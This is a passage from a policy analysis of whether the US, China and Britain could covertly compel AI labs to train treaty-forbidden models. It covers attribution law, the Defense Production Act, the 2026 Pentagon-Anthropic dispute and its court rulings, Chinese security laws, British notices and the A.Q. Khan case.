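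The prosecution still seems to have hurt Halkbank, which expected the deal to improve its access to international funding and foreign banks. A former executive, Mehmet Hakan Atilla, also served most of a 32-month prison sentence after his conviction in 2018. A state-owned AI lab could similarly expect years of restricted business, a risk of arrest for managers who travel, and a fair chance that its government would eventually negotiate an end to the case. A private company would have to negotiate and pay for a settlement itself.

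### Why governments prefer deniable arrangements

Inspectors in South Korea took samples, measured material, examined records, interviewed scientists and visited the manufacturers of laser components. They also used a computer model of the experiment to check the enrichment levels that South Korea had reported. Such work can establish what happened. At another site, in Seoul, samples from 1997 contained traces of plutonium, and in March 2004 South Korea acknowledged an experiment from 1982. But inspectors could not confirm how much uranium metal the institute had made in laboratories it had since dismantled.

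Chip logs and power records could show that a training run took place and roughly how large it was, but not who wanted it. To attribute the run to a state, an inspector would need the lab's charter and share register, board minutes and messages from the weeks before the run, payment records, and the names of officials who attended reviews. Records of who received the finished model would also help. The government can classify nearly all of this. The International Law Commission left questions of evidence out of its Articles, so treaty parties would have no agreed standard of proof unless they wrote one.

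In 1898, during a dispute between Italy and Peru, Spain explained why states are held responsible for their officials' acts. If a government could disown those acts, there would usually be no practical way to prove whether the official had acted on orders. Article 7 solves that problem for officials, but it does not apply to private contractors. If a state moves a forbidden project from a ministry to a friendly company, the accuser therefore has to prove that the state ordered the work.

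States have previously distanced themselves from acts they may have ordered or allowed. After Israelis seized the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann in Argentina in 1960, Israel's foreign minister called his captors a "volunteer group" and neither admitted nor denied her government's part. A Security Council resolution implied that Israel had at least known and consented, but Israel already had Eichmann and went on to try him. Pakistan blamed the sale of its nuclear technology on one scientist, A.Q. Khan. In China, the Communist Party has influence inside companies and may use it without leaving a written order.

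The accusing government may also prefer to blame a rogue company. A formal finding against a state creates pressure to respond, perhaps by leaving the treaty, while blaming a company lets both governments save face and shut the project down. If that happens repeatedly, though, every member learns that violating the treaty through a contractor has few consequences.

A government that avoids giving a company orders so that it can deny involvement has less control over the model. The company can train the wrong model, sell it to someone else or lose it to thieves. The more a government wants to use a model in its own weapons or intelligence work, the more closely it will want to supervise the training, and supervision creates the records and witnesses that an inspector needs.

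## What the United States can compel AI companies to do

A secret order to train a forbidden model, like the one in the last of those three cases, would need some basis in American law. No statute gives the president a general power to make a private developer train a model, but several grant related powers. Some let the government demand work or information, while others only let it stop a company from selling or publishing something.

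### Ordering work

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to put American industry to work on the Korean War. The Act's core is Title I, which contains two quite different powers (Rozenshtein 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*).

The president can require a company to fill a defence order before anyone else's. An AI company would then have to serve the Pentagon first, with the same model it sells to other customers. Agencies use this power regularly, including for software, and nobody seriously disputes it. It might be most useful to a state AI project for getting computing power. Suppliers already sell chips and data centre time, so a government lab could demand them ahead of commercial customers.

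The other power lets the president make a company accept a contract. It also lets him allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks necessary for national defence. The government used it to ration metals such as aluminium and copper during the Korean War, and the Trump and Biden administrations used it to redirect vaccines and test kits during the pandemic. Otherwise it is largely untested. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military's highest appeals court, found that the government had barely used allocation since Korea.

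If the president used this second power to order a lab to exceed a treaty's cap on computing power, the lab would argue that the Act covers only products a company already makes. A Commerce Department regulation partly supports that reading, because it lets a company reject a priority order for an item it does not supply unless the department directs otherwise. Baker also thinks Congress would have needed to state such a power clearly, and the Supreme Court has recently been sceptical of officials who claim vast powers based on vague wording. The government would reply that training models is the lab's ordinary business and that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology. Some agencies have long claimed that they can order products a company does not ordinarily make.

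Rozenshtein thinks the government's case weakens as its demands move away from priority access to existing products, and he treats an order to strip a model's safety training as close to a demand for a new product. An order for a larger version of a model the lab already sells is arguably closer to the lab's ordinary work, so the government would have a better chance of defending it. Such an order would also avoid part of the free speech objection, which is strongest when the state forces a company to build values it rejects into its model.

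The penalties for refusing are small. Under the U.S. Code's *Penalties* section, wilful refusal carries a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. A general sentencing law can raise a company's fine to $200,000, which is still trivial for a large lab. Executives may care more about the prison term. The president can also ask a court to enforce the order, after which defiance would be contempt. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who has studied how the Act applies to AI, expects a company would comply under protest and immediately ask a court to suspend the order. If the order was secret, the court case might be too, and treaty partners would then learn nothing from it.

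### Demanding information

Title VII of the Act lets the president require reports, issue subpoenas, inspect premises and take sworn testimony, according to the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*. The penalty for refusal is the same as under Title I. President Biden used this power to make AI companies report on their training runs and safety tests, under an executive order that has since been rescinded.

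To comply with an AI treaty, the United States could use Title VII to make its companies declare large training runs. Sharing those declarations with other countries would be harder, because if a company asks for confidentiality, officials may not disclose the information unless the president finds that withholding it would be against the interest of national defence. An official who discloses it anyway faces the same fine and prison term as someone who refuses to report.

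Most of the Act expires on 11 December 2026 at the latest. Congress has recently renewed it for short periods, first to January 2026, then to September, and then for the length of a temporary funding law, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027*. A House bill would extend the Act to September 2031 but allow Title I orders only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). This condition would do little to restrain a determined president, because presidents often declare national emergencies and leave them in force for years.

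A lapse in the Defense Production Act would not reliably protect a treaty. The power to demand information continues for two years after the Act lapses. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, the Act has lapsed at least twice in the last 40 years, in 1990–91 and in late 2025. The first lapse covered the Gulf War's entire air and ground campaign, but President George H.W. Bush used older laws to keep giving military orders priority.

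### Stopping and hiding work

The main emergency economic power is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. After declaring an emergency over a largely foreign threat, the president can block transactions and freeze property in which a foreign country or person has an interest. Violators face up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The president could use the law to cut a lab off from foreign customers or investors, but not to make it train anything. In 2020 two federal courts blocked its use to restrict the video app TikTok, largely because the law exempts exchanges of information. The Supreme Court has since struck down the core of the emergency tariffs Trump imposed under it.

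Export controls also let the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends controlled technology abroad or shows it to a foreign employee in the United States. These rules can limit a product at home too, because a company may be unable to separate foreign users from American ones. The June 2026 restrictions that led Anthropic to close access to Claude Fable 5 are the clearest recent case of the US government holding back an existing frontier model. They limited who could use the model, so they are weaker evidence that Washington could stop a training run.

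An invention secrecy order forbids an inventor from publishing an invention or seeking patents on it abroad. Under a 1951 law, defence agencies can ask for one when they think disclosing something in a patent application would harm national security. The order lasts up to a year and can be renewed. An inventor who breaks it can lose the patent, be fined up to $10,000 and be imprisoned for up to two years, while one who obeys can claim compensation. In 1978 the government imposed an order on George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin who had designed a cipher device, and withdrew it after he protested publicly. AI labs can mostly avoid the law by keeping their training methods as trade secrets instead of applying for patents.

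The government can generally classify a lab's work only after becoming involved in it. The 2009 executive order on classified information applies to material that the government owns or controls, or that is produced by or for the government, so it does not cover a lab's own research. If a lab trains a model under a classified contract, the government can classify the model, the contract and the training records, and an employee who talks about them risks prosecution under the Espionage Act. Nuclear weapons design is an exception because a 1954 law makes it secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. Congress has passed no such law for AI.

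Classification weakens a treaty more than these other powers do because it can remove the public records and willing witnesses that would reveal the work, though it cannot compel companies to do that work.

### Taking the company

In April 1952, hours before a strike, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. The existing managers were to keep running them on the government's behalf. The companies sued, and in June the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that the president had no power to seize the mills. Congress had not authorised the seizure, and in 1947 it had rejected a proposal to allow seizures in labour disputes. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a concurring opinion, which later courts have followed more than the majority opinion, that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will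 of Congress.

The Defense Production Act once had a title that let the government requisition property, but Truman's lawyers called its procedure too cumbersome. Congress let that title expire in 1953 and repealed it in 2009. One older seizure power remains, in the Selective Service Act of 1948, which lets the president order supplies that Congress has authorised for the armed forces and take over a plant that refuses to deliver. Refusal carries up to three years in prison, a harsher penalty than any in Title I of the Defense Production Act. The 1948 law covers "articles or materials", and a court might well decide that a trained model is neither.

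A president who seized an AI lab without authority from Congress would probably lose in court, but the staff might finish a training run before the ruling. Truman held the steel mills for nearly two months in 1952 before the Supreme Court ruled against him. Congress could authorise a seizure, as it has done in wartime, but the government would then have to pay fair compensation. Anthropic's reported valuation of over $900 billion is about 30 times the $30.4 billion that the Pentagon requested for all Defense Production Act spending in fiscal year 2027.

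### Protection for companies that obey

The Defense Production Act has a broad liability shield. Under the U.S. Code, no one is liable for "damages or penalties" for an act that results directly or indirectly from complying with an order under the Act, even if a court later declares the order invalid. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), this provision does not expire with the rest of the Act.

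The shield's coverage of invalid orders matters for a treaty. If Congress had made it a crime to exceed the treaty's cap, an order to exceed it would probably be unlawful, because nothing in the Act lets the president suspend criminal law. But a company that obeyed could still claim the shield. A prosecutor might answer that "penalties" means fines and the shield does not cover prison for executives, or that a company cannot rely on an order it knew to be illegal. Congress could settle the question by making the treaty's implementing law override the shield.

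The liability shield does not bind foreign courts or require the government to repay a company's losses. Two makers of Agent Orange, a herbicide that the US military sprayed in Vietnam, had produced it under compulsory orders and later paid to settle veterans' claims. In 1996, the Supreme Court ruled that the government did not have to reimburse them.

A company that takes a defence contract voluntarily has to rely instead on the government contractor defence, which the Supreme Court set out in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). The father of a Marine pilot sued the maker of the helicopter in which his son had drowned, because its escape hatch opened outwards against the pressure of the water. The Court held, by 5 votes to 4, that a contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned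 of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. A request for "the most capable model possible" is probably not a reasonably precise specification. The defence would also not help a company charged with breaking a federal statute, because it applies to injury claims under state law.

The state secrets privilege lets the government withhold evidence whose disclosure would harm national security, and courts sometimes dismiss the whole case as a result. In 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed a suit against Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary, by men who said it had helped the CIA fly them to countries where they were tortured. Only the government can claim the privilege. A government that had ordered a training run forbidden by treaty could therefore use it to protect the developer from lawsuits, and a later administration could withdraw that protection.

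Congress can also protect companies from lawsuits over help they have already given the government. After the attacks of September 2001, telephone companies helped the government conduct surveillance without court warrants. Customers filed dozens of suits once the program became public. In July 2008 Congress told courts to dismiss the suits if the attorney general certified that the president had authorised the help and that officials had assured the company in writing that it was lawful. The courts then dismissed them. An AI developer asked to break a treaty might reasonably expect similar protection.

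### The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic tested how far a company can resist government demands. It had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified networks, according to the National Law Review. The contract barred the use of Anthropic's Claude models for mass domestic surveillance and in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had accepted those terms, but in January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all of the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days.

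On Tuesday, 24 February, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act if he did not agree by Friday. Rozenshtein, writing the next day, thought that neither side had a clear legal case. The government could argue that it wanted the same model on different terms, and Anthropic could argue that the restrictions were part of what it sold. He leaned slightly towards the government because the allocation power is so broadly worded. He added that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat alone changed the company's behaviour.

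The threat did not work. On 27 February Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the company was a supply chain risk, a label the government had historically reserved for foreign adversaries. He also told military contractors to cut commercial ties with Anthropic. On 3 March he issued a formal determination under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered Anthropic's products removed from Pentagon systems within 180 days.

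The government stopped buying from Anthropic and tried to make others stop too, but did not force the company to work for it. The two sides kept negotiating. According to Mondaq, the day after the first designation became final, the Pentagon official who wrote the only analysis behind it emailed Amodei that they were "very close here" on terms.

### Two courts and two rulings

Anthropic challenged the first designation in California, and Judge Rita Lin suspended it on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled for the company on four of its five claims. The law behind that designation defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she found nothing in the record showing that Anthropic's conduct met that definition. She also found that the government had punished the company for speaking publicly about the dispute and given it no notice or chance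 to reply. The government conceded that Hegseth had no authority to stop contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The company lost only its claim that Trump's order to the agencies exceeded his powers.

The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, upheld the FASCSA designation of Anthropic by 2 votes to 1 on 25 September. FASCSA is worded more broadly, covering the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. Judge Gregory Katsas, for the majority, held that training a model to refuse certain tasks is manipulation, and that the company's motives are irrelevant. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes his concern that a defence system using Claude might "fail to engage". The majority also accepted that the Pentagon needed a "clean break" and found that it had acted because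 Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of what the company said in public.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "otherwise manipulate" in light of the surrounding words, which describe hostile or deceptive acts, and warned that the government could now call any contractor a security threat for enforcing lawful restrictions the government disliked. The majority also had less factual support than its conclusion suggests. The government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the version of Claude already deployed on government systems, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), and Anthropic had resolved the refusals the court cited.

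The two rulings do not formally conflict, because they interpret different statutes. But Lin called the government's motive retaliation, while Katsas called it a disagreement over a contract. The FASCSA designation remains in force, and defence contractors still cannot use Claude in their defence work.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request and called the designation a pretext. The government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

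### What refusal cost

Anthropic kept its restrictions, and no court ordered it to drop them. It lost its federal business and had to litigate on two fronts for most of a year, but the D.C. Circuit noted that its reported valuation rose past $900 billion after the exclusion. A company with large private revenue can evidently survive this kind of punishment, but a smaller lab that depends on defence contracts might not.

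The case is less reassuring for a treaty than for Anthropic. Other leading AI companies had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and xAI had also accepted them for classified work. A government that wants a model the treaty forbids needs only one capable lab to agree, so another lab's refusal may do little more than delay it. Anthropic also won support from former officials by explaining its refusal in public, which a firm under a secret order could not do.

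No court decided whether the Defense Production Act allows the government to compel an AI company to change its model or its terms, so the next defence secretary can still threaten to use it. The September ruling adds a second threat, which does not depend on a power to compel. Under the majority's reading, the government can punish a company for the safety limits it trains into its model. A lab that built a treaty's rules into its model, so that the model refused to help train a larger one, could conceivably face the same designation.

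### Control without ownership

Since 2024, some writers on AI policy have defended the soft nationalization thesis, that Washington will gradually gain control of AI developers through rules, contracts, security requirements and informal pressure. Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, predicted in 2024 that the change would be more abrupt, with the government running its own project by 2027 or 2028.

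Much of what happened in 2026 fits the gradual version. In both the restriction on Fable 5 and the Anthropic designations, the government used existing laws against a lab in new ways. Colin Grabow of the libertarian Cato Institute, a critic of such intervention, argues similarly that the Defense Production Act has turned from a wartime measure into a general tool for presidents of both parties (Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*).

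Some of the government's influence did not rely on legal powers. Jensen Huang resigned in November 2026 as chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that frontier AI runs on. Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors to take him back, and the board reinstated him 11 days after he left (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

The executive order behind the voluntary regime for frontier models is the mildest of these measures, since an executive order cannot impose fines on private companies unless a statute allows it. It matters because the labs will get used to dealing with the National Security Agency. If Congress or a later president made the regime compulsory, the officials and procedures would already be in place.

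How much control the proposed equity stakes could give the government depends on their terms. In August 2025 the government took about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel and agreed to vote with its board on most matters, which gave it a share of any profits but little control. Two months earlier it had received a single "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which is worth almost nothing as an investment but lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters or closing certain plants. A similar share in OpenAI could let the government block the public release of a model if it included a veto over releases, so a treaty partner should ask to see the terms of a stake before considering its size.

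The thesis has clear limits. Nearly all of these tools let the government stop, delay or punish what companies do, and the few that can compel particular work are untested for AI. Labs still choose what to train and sell mostly to private customers. The pattern also comes largely from one administration, whose opponents will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. Incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate ties between the White House and the industry, but a Democratic Congress might well give the government more formal power over AI companies.

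Informal control is difficult for a treaty to address because it leaves little to attribute to the United States. If the government ordered a forbidden training run under Title I, the run would be an act of the United States. A president who helps decide who runs a company has not instructed it to train anything, and this influence would fall well short of effective control over its training runs. But a chief executive who owes his job to the president may still guess which model the president wants and train it.

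## What China and Britain can compel AI companies to do

Like the United States, China and Britain have published no law that plainly lets the government order a company to train a particular model in peacetime. They differ in what the government can do instead and in how much of it outsiders would see.

### Duties in Chinese law

China has passed a series of security laws since Xi Jinping came to power. The best known is the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), amended in 2018. Article 7 requires organizations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work and keep its secrets. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies demand that help. Their officers can enter restricted premises, inspect files and, if they pay for it, take over a company's buildings and communications equipment. The police can detain people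 for up to 15 days for obstructing these officers, and serious cases can lead to prosecution.

An agency could use these articles to inspect a lab, copy a model or occupy a data center. A new training run would be harder to describe as help with intelligence work, unless an intelligence agency wanted the model for itself.

The broader *National Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015) is less detailed. In DigiChina's English translation, Article 77 obliges citizens and organizations to give security agencies and the military "the necessary support and assistance". The law's definition of national security includes the sustained development of the economy, so officials could easily bring frontier AI under it. But the law sets out no procedure for making a demand and leaves the penalties for refusing to other laws.

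China's 2010 law on defence mobilization comes closest to giving the state power to order a training run. The standing committee of the legislature decides on a mobilization and the president initiates it, after which a mobilization committee can issue directives to businesses, according to the Library of Congress (2010). The grounds include war and threats to sovereignty, unification or territorial integrity, so a crisis over Taiwan would qualify. SHINE's *Mobilization law for defense meets key test* reports that the law obliges everyone to accept the requisition of civilian resources. LexisNexis' *National Defense Mobilization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2010) lists a chapter on the research, development and production of military goods, which would most naturally cover a model built for the army.

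China Daily's *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020) entitles companies to fair compensation for "direct economic losses", which probably leaves out the profits a lab would have made from other customers. Datenna (2026), a firm that sells research on Chinese companies, lists the sectors that must provide defence services once mobilization begins, including telecoms, network security, energy and defence research. The list does not name AI. Treaty partners would probably learn of a mobilization, because it requires a formal decision by the legislature, but they might not learn what the government had ordered any one company to do.

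China's revised Counter-Espionage Law of 2023 affects what information can leave a company more than what it makes. According to the US government's counterintelligence centre (NCSC, 2023), the law extends espionage beyond state secrets to any documents, data or items related to national security interests, without defining those interests. A log of chip use might well count. Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a Swedish brief on the intelligence law, adds that China now also protects "work secrets", which are less sensitive than state secrets but could do harm if leaked. A lab that gave a foreign inspector its electricity records could therefore be breaking Chinese law, unless China changed that law when it joined the treaty.

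### The argument over Article 7

Foreign governments and companies have argued about Article 7 since 2017, mostly because of Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. Tanner (2017) gives the broad reading in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*. The law does not define intelligence work, and it ties that work to Xi's concept of comprehensive national security, which could cover almost any subject. It does not explicitly allow anyone to refuse. It punishes obstruction without distinguishing it from a failure to help, and it has no procedure for suspending an improper demand.

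Jeremy Daum, a lawyer who translates Chinese legislation, argued in 2024 for a narrower reading of Article 7. He doubts that its drafters meant to make companies gather or share information. The duty applies only "in accordance with law", so other statutes, such as the one protecting personal data, may limit it. It has no penalty of its own, since the law punishes only obstruction. Article 11, the best guide to what the agencies are supposed to collect, describes information about foreign-linked conduct that threatens China. Article 2 weakens this last argument, because it also gives intelligence work the much wider purpose of informing major national decisions.

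Both camps can cite the drafting history. The May 2017 draft listed enterprises among those with a duty to help, while the final text lists only "organizations" and citizens. Tanner sees the change as a concession to critics but doubts it will protect companies much. Carlsson thinks the legislators chose the undefined word "organizations" to cover every kind of organization. Her reading fits the text better, since a company is an organization in ordinary language.

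In 2019 the Financial Times quoted a Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs, Zhang Yesui, as saying that organizations had to assist intelligence work but that China asked its companies to obey local laws abroad. Huawei went further and denied that Chinese law could make it build secret access into its equipment. *Huawei and the ambiguity of China's intelligence and counter-espionage laws* (Hoffman and Kania, 2018) compares that claim with the wording of Article 7. Huawei had commissioned an opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, whose managing partner is also a deputy Communist Party secretary, according to Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy*. Huawei also cited a review by the London firm Clifford Chance, which included a disclaimer that it was not a legal opinion on Chinese law.

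Donald Clarke, an American professor of Chinese law, found Zhong Lun's argument unconvincing and beside the point. In *Huawei: Taking a Fall, Hoping for a Call* he describes China as a "Leninist state that does not recognize any limits to government power", with many ways to press a company besides prosecution. Carlsson agrees that the duty to help rests more on power and custom than on any statute. Even Daum accepts that a company would struggle to refuse a direct request. An assessor can therefore assume that a Chinese lab would comply without settling what Article 7 means.

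The dispute matters more for data centres abroad. Zhong Lun argued that Huawei's foreign subsidiaries fall outside the law, while Carlsson thinks a Chinese parent company could instruct its subsidiaries to cooperate. If a Chinese lab trained a forbidden model in, say, Malaysia, the Malaysian government could still inspect the building and cut off the power.

### Steering a lab without owning it

Beijing has little need to nationalize its AI labs, according to *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (The Cairo Review, 2026). The article instead describes China's approach as "state steering", in which officials can shape what private companies do through party channels, licences, state purchases, partnerships with state-owned enterprises and access to computing power.

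The Chinese Communist Party expects any workplace with at least three party members to have a party cell, and company law requires firms to accommodate it. A cell in a private lab gives officials a regular contact inside the company, though it has no formal vote on which models to train.

The state also buys small shareholdings that come with special rights. In 2021 a fund linked to China's internet regulator bought 1 percent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok and develops some of China's leading AI models, and received one of the subsidiary's three board seats. The stake is a fifth the size of the one Altman reportedly suggested for American sovereign funds, but it probably gives the state more influence. For attribution, having a state director is some evidence that the government knew about a training run, but very weak evidence that it ordered one.

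Control of computing power may be China's strongest means of influencing training itself. The Cairo Review cites the current five-year plan, which provides for the state to buy and lease computing services and to monitor and dispatch computing capacity nationally. The agency that manages the central government's enterprises is also pressing them to build more computing capacity. In August 2025, press reports said that officials had urged DeepSeek, a private lab in Hangzhou, to train its next model on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. Technical problems reportedly delayed the model and led DeepSeek to return to Nvidia's chips for training. If the reports are right, officials influenced a frontier training run without any known legal order.

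Licences apply at a later stage. A company must register a generative AI service with the internet regulator before offering it to the public, which lets the regulator delay a release. The rules do not cover models that a developer keeps to itself, so a covert project would need no licence.

According to the Cairo Review, Beijing holds back from taking over AI labs because China's best ones depend on elite engineers, commercial customers and room to experiment. A nationalized lab could lose its researchers and fall behind even with more chips. The article predicts harsher measures only in exceptional conditions, such as a military crisis, a lab that resists guidance on security work, or evidence that American labs had crossed a dangerous threshold while China's private firms pursued other aims. Even then, it predicts tighter licensing and direct instructions before any seizure.

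The argument about incentives is persuasive, but it relies heavily on policy documents. These describe the system as Beijing wants outsiders and officials to see it, and they would not include secret instructions. A phone call telling a lab to exceed the treaty's cap would be enough to make the run an act of the Chinese state, if a treaty partner could prove the call took place.

### What Chinese labs do for the military

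Military-civil fusion is China's policy of sharing technology, staff and facilities between civilian industry and the armed forces. Xi has chaired a central party commission on it since 2017. The policy operates largely through contracts, subsidies and joint research, but American officials sometimes describe it as if it put every Chinese company at the army's disposal. It is therefore better evidence of how willing the state is to use private technology than of what a given lab has done.

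The Cairo Review finds "no evidence" that Chinese AI labs have been deeply involved in the country's military industry. It contrasts them with Anthropic, which has placed engineers inside the US National Security Agency. The US government disagrees about the Chinese labs. In January 2025 the Commerce Department restricted exports to Zhipu, a Beijing lab, for allegedly helping to modernise China's military. Zhipu denied the allegation. In June 2025 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek was aiding military and intelligence operations and appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the armed forces and related bodies.

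These claims are compatible if "involved" means different things. DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download, so an army unit can install one without the company's help or knowledge. The procurement records are good evidence that the Chinese military uses the models, but they do not show that DeepSeek trained any model at the military's request. The sources available by late 2026 contain no evidence of such training, though military contracts are often secret and a lab would have good reason to keep quiet.

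### British notices

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the home secretary issue a technical capability notice, which makes a telecommunications operator build or keep the technical means to carry out future surveillance warrants. The notice can require the operator to remove encryption that the operator itself applied. The police or the intelligence agencies still need a separate warrant for any surveillance. Foreign companies with users in Britain also count as operators.

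Before issuing a notice, the minister must consider its benefits, cost and technical feasibility, and the number of users affected. A judicial commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge, must then approve the notice as necessary and proportionate. The company can ask the minister to review the notice and need not comply in the meantime, although a 2024 amendment bars it from making access harder by changing its service during the review. The company can also take its case to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance.

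Neither the company nor its staff may disclose a notice's existence or contents without the minister's permission, and this ban has no expiry date. The government's practice is to neither confirm nor deny that a notice exists.

A company that offers a chatbot in Britain could plausibly count as an operator, because the act's definition covers services that help people create or store communications. The government could then use such a notice to make the company keep users' conversations readable, but not to order a training run. A related power, the national security notice, has looser wording. It lets the minister require an operator in Britain to take steps that the minister considers necessary for national security, including providing services that help an intelligence agency work more effectively. The same gag and judicial approval apply. A minister might try to use this power to obtain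 computing power or a private copy of an existing model from a company such as Google, whose AI lab DeepMind is based in London. An order to train something new would need a very broad reading of the wording.

### Apple's encryption order

In January 2025 the British government reportedly gave Apple a notice about Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that prevents even Apple from reading most of what a customer stores in its cloud. The Washington Post revealed the demand in February and said it covered users worldwide. Apple could not legally confirm the demand. On 21 February the company stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain, but this did not satisfy the demand for users elsewhere. Apple also challenged the notice at the tribunal.

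The Home Office wanted even the existence of the case kept secret. In April the tribunal refused, ruling that it could publish the bare fact of Apple's claim without harming national security. In August Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. But in October newspapers reported that the Home Office had issued a second notice in September, this time limited to British users' data. By then the tribunal had published no ruling on whether the first notice was lawful, and new British users still could not turn the setting on.

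The leak and the pressure from Washington that followed it were more effective than Apple's challenge in court, but even they only narrowed the demand. The case may also be a poor guide to how secret a British order to an AI lab would be. Millions of people used Apple's product and noticed when it withdrew a feature, but a lab under a notice about an unreleased model would have nothing to withdraw.

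Britain's lack of a law for ordering particular work may not matter much in an emergency, because Parliament can pass one quickly. On 12 April 2025 it met to stop the Chinese owner of British Steel from closing the country's last blast furnaces. By that evening ministers could legally direct how steel companies used their plants, and anyone who disobeyed faced up to two years in prison. Within days, a British government with a majority could therefore get the kind of authority over AI labs that Truman lacked over the steel mills, though it would have to debate at least the general power in public.

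### The three countries compared

| | China | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope of the power | Broad duties to help security agencies and the military; power to direct businesses after mobilization; strong informal pressure | Narrow in peacetime: access to communications and help for intelligence agencies | Priority for defence orders; a wider power over contracts and resources, untested for AI training |
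| Secrecy | Companies must keep state and intelligence secrets; informal requests may leave no record | Gag on every notice, with no expiry date | No general gag; the government can classify work done for it |
| Judicial review | Companies can complain to the authorities; courts do not hear suits over acts of national defence | A judicial commissioner approves each notice; a tribunal hears challenges | Companies can sue and ask a court to suspend the order |
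| Public refusal | None known | Partial: Apple withdrew a feature and went to the tribunal, but could not confirm the notice | Yes: Anthropic in 2026, over contract terms |

Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, said in 2019 that he would refuse a government request for customers' data, but Huawei says it has never received one. Chinese executives have reason not to refuse such a request. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised the country's financial regulators in a speech. Ten days later the authorities halted his payments company Ant Group's share sale, which would have been the largest ever.

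If a treaty partner asked labs in Britain, China and the United States whether they had received a secret order, a denial from any of them would be weak evidence that no order existed. A British company under a notice could not lawfully answer yes, and a Chinese company might be committing a crime if it did. An American company's answer would depend on whether the government had classified the work.

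## Whether states punish their own violators: the A.Q. Khan case

If a forbidden project is exposed, other governments usually depend on the home government to prosecute the people who ran it. Pakistan had to decide whether to prosecute Abdul Qadeer Khan, the metallurgist who ran its uranium enrichment laboratory and sold enrichment technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. He confessed on television in February 2004, and President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day. No Pakistani has stood trial for the sales.

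### The Dutch conviction

From 1972 Khan worked in the Netherlands for an engineering firm that served Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium in centrifuges, cylinders that spin very fast. In January 2006 Dutch ministers told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that a security official at the economics ministry had Khan moved away from centrifuge work in 1975, but that a limited inquiry found no grounds for doing more. Around the end of that year Khan went to Pakistan on holiday and stayed there. Frits Veerman, a colleague who had warned the firm's managers about him, lost his job.

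Exactly what Khan took is still unclear. In 1979 the Washington Post reported that he had left with lists of subcontractors and "probably blueprints" (Mian 2007, *A review of Nuclear Black Markets*). The Dutch economics minister told the 2006 debate that Khan had probably taken contacts and knowledge of suppliers but no blueprints. An opposition MP answered that inspectors had since found matching blueprints in Iran. The MP seems more likely to be right, since the first centrifuges Pakistan built and sold closely resembled Urenco's.

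Dutch prosecutors began investigating in about 1979, when it emerged that Pakistan was enriching uranium. In 1983 a court sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison for stealing nuclear secrets. An appeals court overturned the verdict because the summons had gone to an address where he no longer lived. Justice minister Piet Hein Donner told the debate that the appeal had not addressed the substance of the verdict. The authorities considered a second trial but closed the case in 1986, because Pakistan would not extradite Khan and nobody knew exactly where to send a new summons. Krista van Velzen, a Socialist MP, objected that he had visited the Netherlands several times since, sometimes with official permission.

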